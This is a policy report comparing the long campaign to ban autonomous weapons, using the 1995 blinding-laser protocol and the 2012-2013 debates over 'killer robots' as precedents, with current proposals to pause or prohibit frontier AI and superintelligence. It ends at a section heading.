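# What the debate over banning autonomous weapons teaches about banning or pausing advanced AI

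## Two proposals to forbid a technology before it does harm

A preemptive prohibition legally bans a technology before it exists or is widely used. Such bans are rare because governments usually act only after harm has occurred. States outlawed anti-personnel landmines in 1997, for example, after decades of civilian casualties. Two campaigns have asked governments to act before the harms they fear occur. Since 2012, a coalition of non-governmental organisations has pressed states to outlaw weapons that choose and attack their targets without human control. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and some legislators have asked governments to pause or prohibit the most capable AI systems.

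The two campaigns share people as well as reasoning. Max Tegmark, a machine-learning researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI training. In November 2026 he also criticized the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Countries had just agreed to extend those talks to 2028 without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Neither campaign has yet obtained an international ban, but the weapons campaign began eleven years earlier, and its history is the closest thing to a trial run for the arguments about advanced AI.

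### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, both use definitions of this kind. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, notes that international talks have not yet produced an agreed definition.

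The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes how an autonomous weapon works. After a person switches it on, its sensors register heat, shape, movement or a radar signal, and it strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. That person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where.

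A weapon can fit this description without using AI. A landmine that explodes under a footstep does, and the ICRC calls such mines rudimentary autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes mines. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) report the complaint that the American definition is so broad it could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. They would rather single out weapons that depend on modern machine learning, arguing that older ones behave predictably. The ICRC's definition excludes drones that steer themselves but attack only targets a person has picked, as well as software that advises a commander.

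The Pentagon sorts weapons by what the operator does. An operator "in the loop" picks the target and the weapon carries out the attack, as with some guided missiles. An operator "on the loop" watches the weapon pick targets and can stop it. When the operator is "out of the loop", the weapon picks targets and attacks them with no further intervention.

Most people accept at least one machine that can fight by itself, the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends a ship against missiles that have got past the fleet's other defences. The US Navy first installed it in 1980, on the USS Coral Sea. It searches, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires on its own, at up to 4,500 rounds a minute, then checks whether it has destroyed the target, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). An incoming missile leaves a crew little time to do any of this by hand. The ICRC, which wants new binding rules on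 autonomous weapons, cites supervised ship defences of this type as evidence that armed forces already limit what they let such weapons do. The targets of these defences are military by nature, and an operator can cancel or suspend the attack. Armed forces also use most autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out.

Campaigners most want to outlaw drones that find and kill people by themselves, and one may already have done so. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a New Scientist report of a Ukrainian test in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Two Russian soldiers reportedly died. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* dates the test to 2024 and quotes a drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy: "We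 just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The story depends on the account of a manufacturer with an interest in the product, and *Line Crossed?* qualifies it with "if true".

A better-documented case is harder to classify. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, says that operators directed the drone to the station and its software chose the target on the last stretch of the flight. Its makers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks, but it failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching them. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first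 deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. On the Pentagon's scale, the drone looks semi-autonomous if the target was the station, which a person chose, but fully autonomous if it was the tank. A ban on weapons that target people might not have covered the drone, since its makers had trained it on objects. The ICRC's proposed restrictions would have covered it, because a civilian petrol station is not a military target by nature and there were civilians around it.

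Armed forces want autonomous weapons partly because they need no constant radio link and so can keep working where the enemy jams signals. Blanchard, who studies the governance of military AI at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that they may also make up for a shortage of soldiers, and that a cheap one is no great loss when it crashes. But Blanchard doubts that the technology by itself will be able to tell civilians from soldiers on a crowded battlefield. Other objections do not depend on how well the weapons perform. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, calls the autonomous targeting of people "a moral line that must not be crossed".

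Most campaigners ask for meaningful human control over each use of force, though states still dispute exactly what that requires. American policy sets a looser standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service stresses that this means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and doesn't require anyone to control it by hand.

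Whether a ban adopted now would still be preemptive depends on which weapons one counts. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few cases in conflict zones but have not been widely deployed. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list many AI-enabled systems as already deployed, including the Russian Lancet and the Turkish Kargu, both loitering munitions (drones that wait over an area and then crash into a target). Their list also includes command software and weapons in which AI only advises a human, so it does not show how many machines kill on their own. The two accounts are compatible because the components are in wide use, while fully autonomous attacks on people are, on the public evidence, still uncommon.

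### Frontier AI and superintelligence

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Investigators who examined wreckage from drones like the one at Zaporizhzhia found a civilian computing module that costs several hundred dollars, with code for recognising certain categories of object. A frontier system, by contrast, is a far larger model trained on vast quantities of text and other data. Training it takes a great deal of compute, meaning the specialised chips and processing used to train and run AI. The same system can write software, analyse documents or plan research.

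The two technologies are somewhat connected. Simmons-Edler and colleagues include Defense Llama, from the American company Scale AI, and the Chinese military's ChatBIT among the systems that developers have demonstrated for command and targeting work. Both adapt a general-purpose language model. They fall outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon because they advise people and do not fire weapons.

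The strongest public AI systems in late 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools, and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Superintelligence is AI that would far outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, although the proposals to ban it, including several bills from 2026, draw the line in different places. Supporters of a ban mainly fear that nobody could control such a system, and some think it could lead to human extinction. Developers are still trying to build superintelligence, whereas much of the argument over autonomous weapons now concerns systems that armies already have.

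### Bans, pauses, conditions and rules

Proposals to restrict a technology differ in what they forbid and in what ends the restriction. A preemptive ban has no built-in end. The ICRC gives two examples from the laws of war. States renounced certain exploding bullets in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 and prohibited blinding laser weapons in 1995.

A pause temporarily halts the development of AI above some level of capability or compute. The 2023 letter proposed a pause of six months. Work resumes when the time is up unless someone acts to extend the halt. A conditional prohibition instead stays in force until certain conditions are met, such as proof that the system is safe, and whoever wants to build the system has to show that the conditions are met. The labels often overlap. For example, the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence is a conditional prohibition, but it is also preemptive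 because no one has built superintelligence yet.

Ordinary regulation allows a technology under certain conditions. The Pentagon's directive regulates autonomous weapons in this way, though many news reports have called it a ban. Three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before armed forces field it. The deputy secretary of defence may waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". A ban can also replace regulation. In 1996 states agreed rules on landmines that required fencing, monitoring and limits on how long a mine stayed live. Most states soon decided these rules were not enough for mines that a person sets off, and a treaty banned those mines the following year.

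Many of the serious proposals on autonomous weapons combine a ban with rules, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. The ICRC would prohibit weapons whose effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain, along with any that target people. It would allow the rest within limits on their targets, on the area and duration of their use, and on how closely a human supervises them. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots also describes its goal, in *About Us*, as a treaty "to prohibit and regulate" these weapons. Blanchard argues that a public debate framed as "ban or bust" obscures this middle ground and may hide agreement that states already have. The policymakers he and a colleague studied were weighing binding treaties against political declarations and against guidance on how existing law applies, and some of them preferred to go step by step.

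### Four recurring arguments

The same four arguments appear in both debates. Opponents of a ban make three of them, and supporters make the fourth, which is about timing.

Opponents first argue that the harm is speculative because nobody has observed it, and that lawmakers who act on a prediction may forbid something harmless or miss the real danger. Supporters reply that governments that wait for proof will act only after people have been harmed. The ICRC says the earliest weapons bans prevented suffering because states did not wait to see the consequences.

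Banning a technology also means losing the good it would have done. The US government argued in a 2018 white paper that automated targeting can let weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. The hoped-for gains from advanced AI are in medicine, science and economic growth. The usual answer is a narrow ban. The ICRC notes that bans on certain weapons for use against people did not hinder the development of lasers and explosive munitions for use against equipment.

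Supporters warn that a ban is achievable only until armies or companies have built the technology and come to rely on it. The ICRC wrote in 2025 that this period was running out for autonomous weapons. Sceptics answer that rushing produces bad law, because it is hard to define a technology that does not exist yet, and that existing rules and smaller steps can serve in the meantime.

Fielding pressure is the push to deploy a technology because rivals have it or because it is useful now. If competitors will go ahead regardless, holding back only means falling behind. American defence officials have said that the United States may be compelled to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Supporters of a ban see this pressure as a reason for an agreement that binds every side and includes verification, so that each party can check that the others are complying.

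For each case below, the report covers who made these four arguments, what evidence they had at the time, and how far later events supported the arguments.

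## The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons

In October 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used such weapons widely. Supporters of early bans often cite this one. In *Precedent for Preemption*, Human Rights Watch offered it as a model for banning autonomous weapons. The legal scholar Crootof (2015) objected in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that the two weapons differ in crucial ways.

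### Nine years of persuasion

Armies use lasers to measure distances and mark targets, but a strong enough beam can also destroy an eye. It may turn the water in the tissue to steam or set off a small explosion at the back of the eyeball, and doctors cannot repair the damage. Sweden first proposed a ban during the talks that led to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty to which states can add protocols on new weapons. Other states rejected the proposal, according to the law professor Watts (2015) in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*. States disagreed about whether blinding a soldier caused unnecessary suffering, which the laws of war forbid, and they worried that a ban would hinder the use of other lasers.

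Sweden tried again in 1986, this time with Switzerland. At an international conference of the Red Cross, the two governments submitted a draft resolution that would have declared the use of laser weapons against people illegal. Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer who took part in the negotiations, recounts what followed in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). A few governments with an interest in the weapons opposed the draft. Most of the others hardly discussed it, because they had not heard of the research and thought such weapons were science fiction. The conference settled for a general appeal to take care when developing new weapons.

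The ICRC then looked for evidence and found signs in military journals that blinding lasers were under development. Between 1989 and 1991 it held four meetings of experts. At the first, they considered whether anyone was likely to make the weapons in quantity and whether the weapons would blind people. At the second, laser and eye specialists studied the technical and medical details. At the third, surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban had argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. Thirty-seven officials from 22 countries attended the last meeting, in April 1991. They could not agree whether existing law prohibited blinding, but the great majority wanted a new CCW protocol.

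This evidence persuaded few governments. According to Doswald-Beck, many officials accepted that the law should protect civilians but found it hard to see why it should limit the injuries soldiers inflict on each other. The case for banning lasers was also hard to make because they neither kill nor strike at random. Other governments did not want to add to the existing treaties to address a danger that nobody had shown to be urgent.

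Public anger about landmines led France to request a conference to review the CCW, and Sweden pressed until the plans also left room for a new protocol. This gave the campaign against blinding lasers an opportunity. In September 1994 the ICRC published an eight-page pamphlet, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. It also sent out answers to the usual objections, including that a ban would interfere with legitimate lasers. Doctors' associations, veterans and organisations of blind people joined the call for a ban. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol and only the United States opposed having one at all. The US objection alone could have blocked the protocol, because the conference was likely to decide by consensus.

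American military lawyers had concluded that blinding enemy soldiers on purpose was legal, as Human Rights Watch reported in 1995. The United States had sent two laser systems, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War, but its forces did not use them.

Two portable lasers then came close to the market. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in South-East Asia, and its sales leaflet listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among the main uses. The US Army was preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, which fitted on an M16 rifle. Its makers described it as a device for jamming optical equipment, but it could permanently blind a person from up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck writes that these products first discouraged the campaigners and then helped them. Ministries that had thought of blinding lasers as a distant prospect could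 now see that one was already being marketed.

In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, some dormant. Its report and the press coverage prompted a high-level review in the Pentagon. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, supporting a ban. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened in Vienna, Perry reversed American policy, saying the Pentagon would prohibit lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and would support negotiations to ban their use. He added that other lasers were vital to American forces and spared civilians by making weapons more accurate.

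On 5 October the Pentagon ordered the Army to stop the rifle-mounted laser. Officials later said they hoped "to stop a proliferation of a new and dangerous weapon". Negotiators in Vienna settled the text of the protocol, also on 5 October, and the conference adopted it on 13 October, when hardly anyone had blinding lasers. The conference's other main task was to strengthen the existing rules on landmines, which armies already used in great numbers. Delegates could not agree on stronger rules, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, recorded that the conference did not complete the task.

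### What the protocol forbids and what it leaves legal

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions* (1995) bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses. The ban applies whether blinding is the weapon's only combat function or one of several. The article also bars states from transferring such weapons to anyone.

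The American delegates wanted the word "specifically" in the ban, but the French understood it to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser with a second purpose. The ICRC persuaded the delegates to make the intended meaning explicit by adding the clause about several functions.

Sweden had also wanted to stop soldiers from aiming any other laser at people's eyes. Britain and the United States objected that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might then face a war crimes charge. The protocol therefore places the duty on states, which must train their forces and take all feasible precautions to avoid blinding people with other lasers.

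Much remains legal:

- Armies may use lasers that dazzle people without blinding them permanently.
- They may keep their rangefinders and target markers, even if these sometimes blind people by accident.
- They may use lasers against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck argues that this cannot cover a laser aimed at binoculars, because the beam would leave the binoculars unharmed and blind the person holding them.
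- States may still make and store blinding lasers. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four replied that this would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it.

The protocol has no inspections and no procedure for dealing with suspected violations. It also permits lasers that burn people to death, as long as their users obey the other laws of war. *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, published in Just Security, calls this an anomaly and questions whether it is wise to ban one technology based on the science and emotions of a particular moment.

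The protocol came into force on 30 July 1998. Watts counted 104 member states in 2015, nearly a third of which had joined more than five years after the protocol took effect. By March 2025 there were 111, according to the UN disarmament office's list, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. Egypt, Iran, North Korea and Syria do not belong even to the parent treaty.

States banned blinding lasers before they were in wide use, but may not have done so before any were deployed. An ICRC press release, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), makes the stronger claim that the ban was the first since 1868 to outlaw a weapon before its deployment on the battlefield. However, Britain had put a "Laser Dazzle Sight" on its warships in the early 1980s and later withdrew it. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) also reports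 that the ICRC itself counted an American soldier among the first known victims of blinding lasers. The soldier was looking through a rangefinder during the 1991 Gulf War when a flash from an Iraqi bunker destroyed the sight in one eye. The flash does not prove that Iraq had a laser built for blinding, since other military lasers can do the same damage.

### Earlier rules on bullets and bombing

We can learn little about early bans in general from one success. Neil Renic, who studies the regulation of armed conflict at the University of Hamburg, works on a project about whether the timing of such rules matters. In a seminar at Oxford University, he distinguished rules made before a weapon's first use in battle, rules made while it is new, and rules made after long and wide use. In a 2025 article on early rules in *International Affairs*, Renic and colleagues compared blinding lasers with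 explosive bullets and aerial bombing, three cases that differed in period, type of weapon and apparent success. For each, they traced what armies hoped to gain from the weapon and what moral objections it met. Because the cases were picked for their variety, they can show how early rules work but not how often they succeed.

Explosive bullets were first made to blow up ammunition wagons. By 1867 they could also explode inside a human body, and in 1868 Russia invited other governments to renounce them. Nineteen states signed the St Petersburg Declaration. Britain made sure that the declaration applied only to wars between signatories, all of them European, so that it could still use the bullets in colonial wars.

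The attempt to restrict bombing was less successful. In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague banned the dropping of explosives from balloons for five years, largely because balloons were inaccurate. By the next conference, in 1907, aircraft had improved, and several major powers would not renew the ban. An aeroplane first bombed an enemy in 1911, and in the First World War all the main belligerents bombed cities. Lawyers drafted rules of air warfare in 1923, but no government adopted them. States did not agree on a full set of rules for attacks from the air until 1977.

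Renic and colleagues conclude that a weapon is easiest to ban early if armies expect little from it and it offends existing moral and legal norms. They also found governments that supported a ban because they expected the weapon to work. Britain refused to ratify the balloon ban of 1899, but by 1907 it feared that air power would threaten its naval supremacy, so it backed renewing the ban. France, Germany and Italy, which had made more progress in aeronautics, opposed the renewal.

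Campaigners against an unused weapon also lack victims to show the public. Renic and colleagues argue that they make up for this by comparing the weapon to something people already condemn, as the ICRC did with gas. Opponents of blinding lasers also pointed out that many countries still executed criminals but none blinded them as punishment. These comparisons rested on solid knowledge, since gas had blinded soldiers and eye specialists could describe in advance what a laser would do to a retina. But the pamphlet did not change American policy by itself. The Pentagon reversed its position a year later, after two lasers had come close to sale and Congress had taken an interest.

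Renic and colleagues also argue that an early rule can be useful even if it fails at first, because later lawmakers can use it as a template. In the 1890s Britain began making the dum-dum, a bullet that expanded in the body without exploding and so fell outside the 1868 declaration. Critics in Parliament complained that it broke the spirit of the declaration. Delegates at The Hague banned expanding bullets in 1899, partly because they resembled the explosive kind, and Britain accepted the ban in 1907. The rules on bombing failed, but the League of Nations cited the 1923 draft when it condemned air raids on Spain and China, and in 1963 a Tokyo court treated the draft as customary law in a case about the atomic bombs.

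The history of bullets supports this argument much better than the history of bombing does. The debates of 1899 drew directly on the reasoning of 1868. But the rules of 1977 came after two world wars, and the memory of burning cities may explain them better than a draft that no government had adopted. It is also hard to say what would count as evidence against the argument, since any failed rule may turn out to be the groundwork for a later one.

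### Whether states gave up anything they wanted

Watts offers a less hopeful explanation of why some bans succeed. States have rarely given up a very effective weapon, and effectiveness may matter more than any other trait in whether a ban succeeds. A weapon can be effective because it reaches enemies that other weapons cannot, or because it can decide a war. Incendiary weapons reach soldiers inside fortifications. States have restricted their use near civilians but still allow it against troops, despite the terrible burns they cause. Nuclear states have refused any specific limit in the laws of war on how they may use nuclear weapons.

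A blinding laser only works on a target in the soldier's direct line of sight, and a rifle can usually hit the same target. Watts suggests that states may have decided that the military gain was too small to justify the suffering the laser causes. It probably also helped that doctors could not treat the injury and that negotiators found wording that protected other lasers.

Much of what happened in 1995 fits this account. Perry gave up only lasers designed to blind and kept all those that the Pentagon called vital. But the United States had resisted a protocol for years, and its Army was hoping for a full production contract for the rifle-mounted laser that summer. Neither makes much sense if the weapon was worthless. It seems more likely that blinding lasers had some military value, but not enough for the Pentagon to hold out against Congress, the press and the ICRC. Watts thinks that most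 lasers then under development were meant to be used against optical equipment. If so, the Pentagon cancelled a weapon that the protocol might have allowed, which is further than a state would go if it were giving up only what it did not want.

The Pentagon also had a selfish reason. The ICRC's experts had warned in 1991 that small, portable lasers would spread quickly, and the Norinco leaflet suggested that they were right. If the lasers did spread, American soldiers would be among the targets. Governments usually respond to a rival's new weapon by building their own, but here the threat gave the Pentagon a reason to favor an agreement, since a government may want a weapon and still prefer that nobody has it.

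The ban on landmines is harder for Watts to explain. Most states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997, even though armies had used them for decades and found them effective. The United States, Russia and China did not agree to the ban. Watts accepts that campaigners can make even a useful weapon notorious, and that politics, timing and personalities may matter more than a weapon's technical qualities.

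The ban seems to have held. In 1996 Doswald-Beck saw signs that Norinco had withdrawn its laser and found no evidence of similar programmes elsewhere. This does not settle the dispute, because blinding lasers would be just as rare if armies had lost interest in them.

Renic argues in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the best chance to control a weapon comes when a version ready for battle seems imminent. A ban can therefore come too early as well as too late. In 1986 most governments would not take blinding lasers seriously. In 1995 they could see the products, and the Pentagon could still cancel its own before soldiers came to rely on them.

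## The 2012 call to ban fully autonomous weapons and the first replies

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report asking states to ban "fully autonomous weapons" by treaty. These weapons were much further off than blinding lasers had been in 1995. The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman pointed out in *Don't Ban Armed Robots in the U.S.*, an article in The New Republic, that no country had publicly shown plans to use fully autonomous weapons designed to target people.

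The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a smaller group, had already been asking for a similar treaty for several years, but Human Rights Watch brought the idea far more attention. Human Rights Watch also proposed a broader ban than the laser protocol's, covering the weapons' development and production as well as their sale, deployment and use.

### The argument of *Losing Humanity*

Human Rights Watch first had to show that the weapons were coming, and it expected them within decades. Few people disputed this. Anderson and Waxman (2012) responded a week after the report with *Human Rights Watch Report on Killer Robots, and Our Critique*. They also put the technology a few decades off and noted that very limited forms already existed. Israel had the Harpy, which finds and destroys radar transmitters. South Korea had guard robots on its northern border with human operators and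 an "automatic mode". Britain's Taranis, a prototype combat drone, could find targets but needed permission to fire at them.

Human Rights Watch then argued that such weapons would break the laws of war. Its "initial evaluation" was that they "would appear to be incapable" of obeying key principles, including distinction and proportionality.

The rule of distinction requires soldiers to tell combatants from civilians and to attack only combatants and military objects. Christof Heyns, an independent expert reporting to the UN Human Rights Council, examined why this would be hard for a machine in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013). The sensors of the time were inadequate, robots could not understand context, and the legal description of a civilian is difficult to turn into code. The law also protects soldiers who are surrendering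 or too badly wounded to fight, so a weapon would have to recognise them as well. Insurgents often wear no uniform, so soldiers can identify them only by their behaviour. In Heyns's example, a weapon would have to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes.

Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Anderson and Waxman wrote in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* that to program this test, engineers would have to assign values to targets, objects and categories of people, estimate the probable harm and gain, and decide how large a difference counts as "excessive". There is no accepted formula for the comparison, and some military lawyers reason from earlier cases instead. The value of a target also changes from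 moment to moment in a battle. Anderson and Waxman thought engineers were a long way from building a machine that could make such judgments in places full of civilians.

These difficulties gave Human Rights Watch a good argument against using autonomous weapons in a crowded city, but a weaker one for banning the whole class. Heyns thought an autonomous weapon might pass both tests in some settings, for example if its operators set it only to return fire on a traditional battlefield. Anderson and Waxman pointed to undersea warfare, where there are few civilians, and suggested that early weapons could follow a crude rule, such as never firing when a person is within a certain distance of the target. They also distinguished illegal weapons from illegal uses of weapons. A weapon is illegal in itself if it cannot be aimed at a specific target or if by its nature it causes unnecessary suffering,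 and neither has to be true of a machine that selects targets. A bullet from an autonomous gun wounds in the same way as any other bullet, so opponents could not object to the injury itself, as campaigners against blinding lasers could.

Human Rights Watch also warned that nobody would be held accountable for unlawful killings. Heyns considered whom a court might hold responsible. Commanders are liable if they do nothing when they know, or should know, that a subordinate plans a crime, but they may not understand a weapon's software well enough to foresee what it will do. So many people build such a weapon that perhaps none of them understands how all its parts interact. Victims could sue the manufacturer, but they would have to sue from a foreign country, often without money. Heyns argued that states should treat the weapon as unlawful if nobody could properly bear the responsibility.

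He also listed some remedies. An army could assign responsibility in advance, or fit the weapons with recorders and review the footage whenever they killed someone. Anderson and Waxman thought the objection gave too much weight to criminal trials, since the laws of war work mainly by binding each side as a whole, through its planning and rules of engagement. They did not want to give up a machine that spared lives just so there would always be someone to prosecute. If any of these remedies works, concern about accountability is a reason for new rules but only a weak reason for a ban.

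The remaining premise was that a ban had to come early. When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began work in April 2013, Human Rights Watch (2013) published a call for a ban "before investments, technological momentum, and new military doctrine make it impossible to stop". Heyns made the same point with an argument from David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People know too little about a technology's risks to write good rules before it exists, and once it exists, too many powerful people have an interest in keeping it. Governments that could build autonomous weapons said they did not envisage using them, but Heyns was not reassured. He noted that armies had first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance and had ruled out attacking with them, until attacking offered an advantage.

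Anderson and Waxman accepted much of this. They called it shortsighted to wait and see, because engineers would soon settle on designs that were hard to change. But they wanted to use the time before then to shape the weapons instead of stopping them as Human Rights Watch wanted.

### Heyns's moratorium

Heyns asked every state to declare a national moratorium, a weaker measure than a ban. It would cover "at least" the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of the weapons, and would last until states had agreed on an international framework. A panel of experts in fields from robotics to philosophy would propose the framework and publish its report within a year.

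A government could declare such a moratorium without first negotiating a treaty. The moratorium would end once states had agreed on the framework, which might then permit some of the weapons, while Human Rights Watch wanted a permanent ban on all of them. Heyns's list also omits development, so engineers could have continued their research as long as they did not test or build the weapons. The moratorium is therefore a conditional prohibition, but ending it depends on political agreement, not proof of safety. Heyns separately put the burden on anyone who wanted to deploy the weapons to give "considerable proof" that a specific use should be allowed in particular circumstances.

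Heyns presented the proposal to the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013 and asked for a "collective pause". According to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, this was the first time states had discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum. Campaigners supported him but kept their own demand. Steve Goose, the arms director at Human Rights Watch, said that every country should carry out the UN call (Human Rights Watch, 2013), and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots asked all states to adopt the moratorium.

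Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology and one of the ban's main critics, also supported a moratorium. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he advised campaigners to ask for one instead of a ban, though he found it hard to imagine states agreeing even to that. People who disagreed about whether the weapons could ever be acceptable could still agree that nobody should deploy them yet.

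### Arkin's case for better-behaved machines

Arkin, whose work the US Army partly funded, began with how badly people behave in war. Soldiers kill civilians to avenge their friends, because they are frightened, badly trained or given unclear orders, and sometimes because they enjoy it. A century and a half of humanitarian law had not stopped them. Arkin doubted that more laws or better training would stop the killing, but he thought machines might.

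Arkin's main reason was that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is armed may shoot first to stay alive, but a robot can move closer, wait and risk being destroyed. Robots would also feel no anger or fear, and they could eventually have better sensors than human eyes and ears. Arkin also hoped they could avoid fitting new information to existing beliefs, as people do under stress. He cited the American warship Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots working alongside soldiers might also report war crimes, and their presence might discourage some.

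Arkin wanted robots to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, not perfectly. He considered this achievable in narrow situations, "but not soon and not easily". His laboratory had tested a prototype only in simulation, and he called the work "baby-steps". If the research succeeded, he thought armies might have a moral duty to use the machines. He noted that Human Rights Watch had argued similarly for precision-guided bombs in cities, and he found it inconsistent to ban autonomous weapons before anyone knew whether they would protect civilians better.

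In a later exchange, Arkin (2015) suggested that robots might clear rooms, deal with snipers or guard a perimeter such as the border between the two Koreas. They would always fight alongside soldiers, and in wars between states, where they would meet fewer civilians. He also wanted them to have an override so that a person could intervene. These limits made the robots he was defending closer to the supervised weapons navies already use than to the machines Human Rights Watch feared. But Heyns had warned that an override may be of little use when a machine acts faster than its supervisor can follow.

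Supporters of a ban replied that software could not replace compassion, which sometimes stops a soldier from firing. Heyns accepted that human soldiers can be depraved, but said they can also show mercy that the law does not require. A machine built to meet the minimum legal standard would never exceed it. He also argued that even if each war killed fewer people, more might die overall, because leaders might go to war more often if they risked none of their own soldiers.

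Anderson and Waxman rejected that last argument. They said that refusing to protect soldiers and civilians in order to discourage politicians from going to war would turn the soldiers and civilians into hostages. The same reasoning would count against drones and high-altitude bombing. Heyns had anticipated the comparison with bombing. He distinguished between reducing the danger to one side and removing it altogether, and he doubted that fighting without any danger to one side could still be called war.

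Nobody could test these forecasts in 2013. The long record of atrocities shows that soldiers could behave much better, but not that robots would. The poor sensors of 2013 were a good reason not to deploy the weapons that year, but weak evidence of what engineers might build by 2040. Arkin was more careful than many of his opponents to say how far off his machines were. That admission weakened his argument against a ban, because a treaty that states could later amend would have sacrificed little in the meantime, as long as it allowed research to continue.

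### Anderson and Waxman's case for gradual norms

Anderson and Waxman expected autonomous weapons to arrive gradually. Armies would automate one function after another because combat was getting faster and an enemy could jam the radio link to a remote operator. They imagined a small armed robot that scouts ahead of infantry in a town. At first it points out a threat and a soldier decides whether to shoot. A later version shoots unless the soldier stops it, and a still later one requests permission only when it calculates that civilians are in danger. It is hard to say which of these steps a treaty should forbid, so they thought states would never agree on a definition.

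They also expected the states most likely to build the weapons to stay out of a treaty or cheat. Checking compliance would be difficult because much of the technology also has civilian uses. In The New Republic they added that a ban on research would give an advantage to whoever ignored it, since law-abiding states would have no autonomous defences. A ban would also prevent benefits that nobody would ever know about, because the machines that might have provided them would not exist. Supporters of a ban, they wrote, "must acknowledge and bear responsibility for this risk".

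They proposed instead that the United States set high standards for its own weapons, review each one against the rules of distinction and proportionality, and disclose as much as it could about the process. It would then work with its allies on common standards. Over time these would become shared expectations, whether or not they were legally binding, and would make selling or using an unlawful weapon more diplomatically damaging.

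Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch answered Anderson and Waxman's first critique within ten days. They published his reply in full in *Tom Malinowski Responds on Autonomous Lethal Systems* (2012) and objected that some of his arguments assumed a ban would be effective. Human Rights Watch later rebutted 12 of its critics' claims in a 2014 paper and 16 of their arguments in *Making the Case* (2016).

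The campaign responded to the problem of definition by asking for a treaty that requires meaningful human control over the use of force. Such a treaty would set out what people must do, so it would not need to define when a robot becomes autonomous. But states would still have to agree on how much control is meaningful, which is much the same problem. Mary Wareham, the campaign's global coordinator, rejected the suggestion that national policies would be enough, saying that only new international law could deal with the dangers.

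Gradual norms share a weakness that Anderson and Waxman found in treaties. They predicted that someone, perhaps in China or Russia, would soon sell a weapon that fires at anyone who is shooting, regardless of any civilians nearby. American best practice is unlikely to deter a government prepared to sell such a weapon. But norms have the advantage that Washington can start on them without anyone else's consent.

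Anderson (2017) later asked why states were in such a hurry to regulate "merely hypothetical" weapons when they showed little interest in a treaty on cyber-weapons, which already existed and were spreading rapidly. Campaigners could reply that states may be unwilling to limit cyber-weapons because they already have them. The campaign wanted to act before the same was true of autonomous weapons.

### Work's charge of immorality

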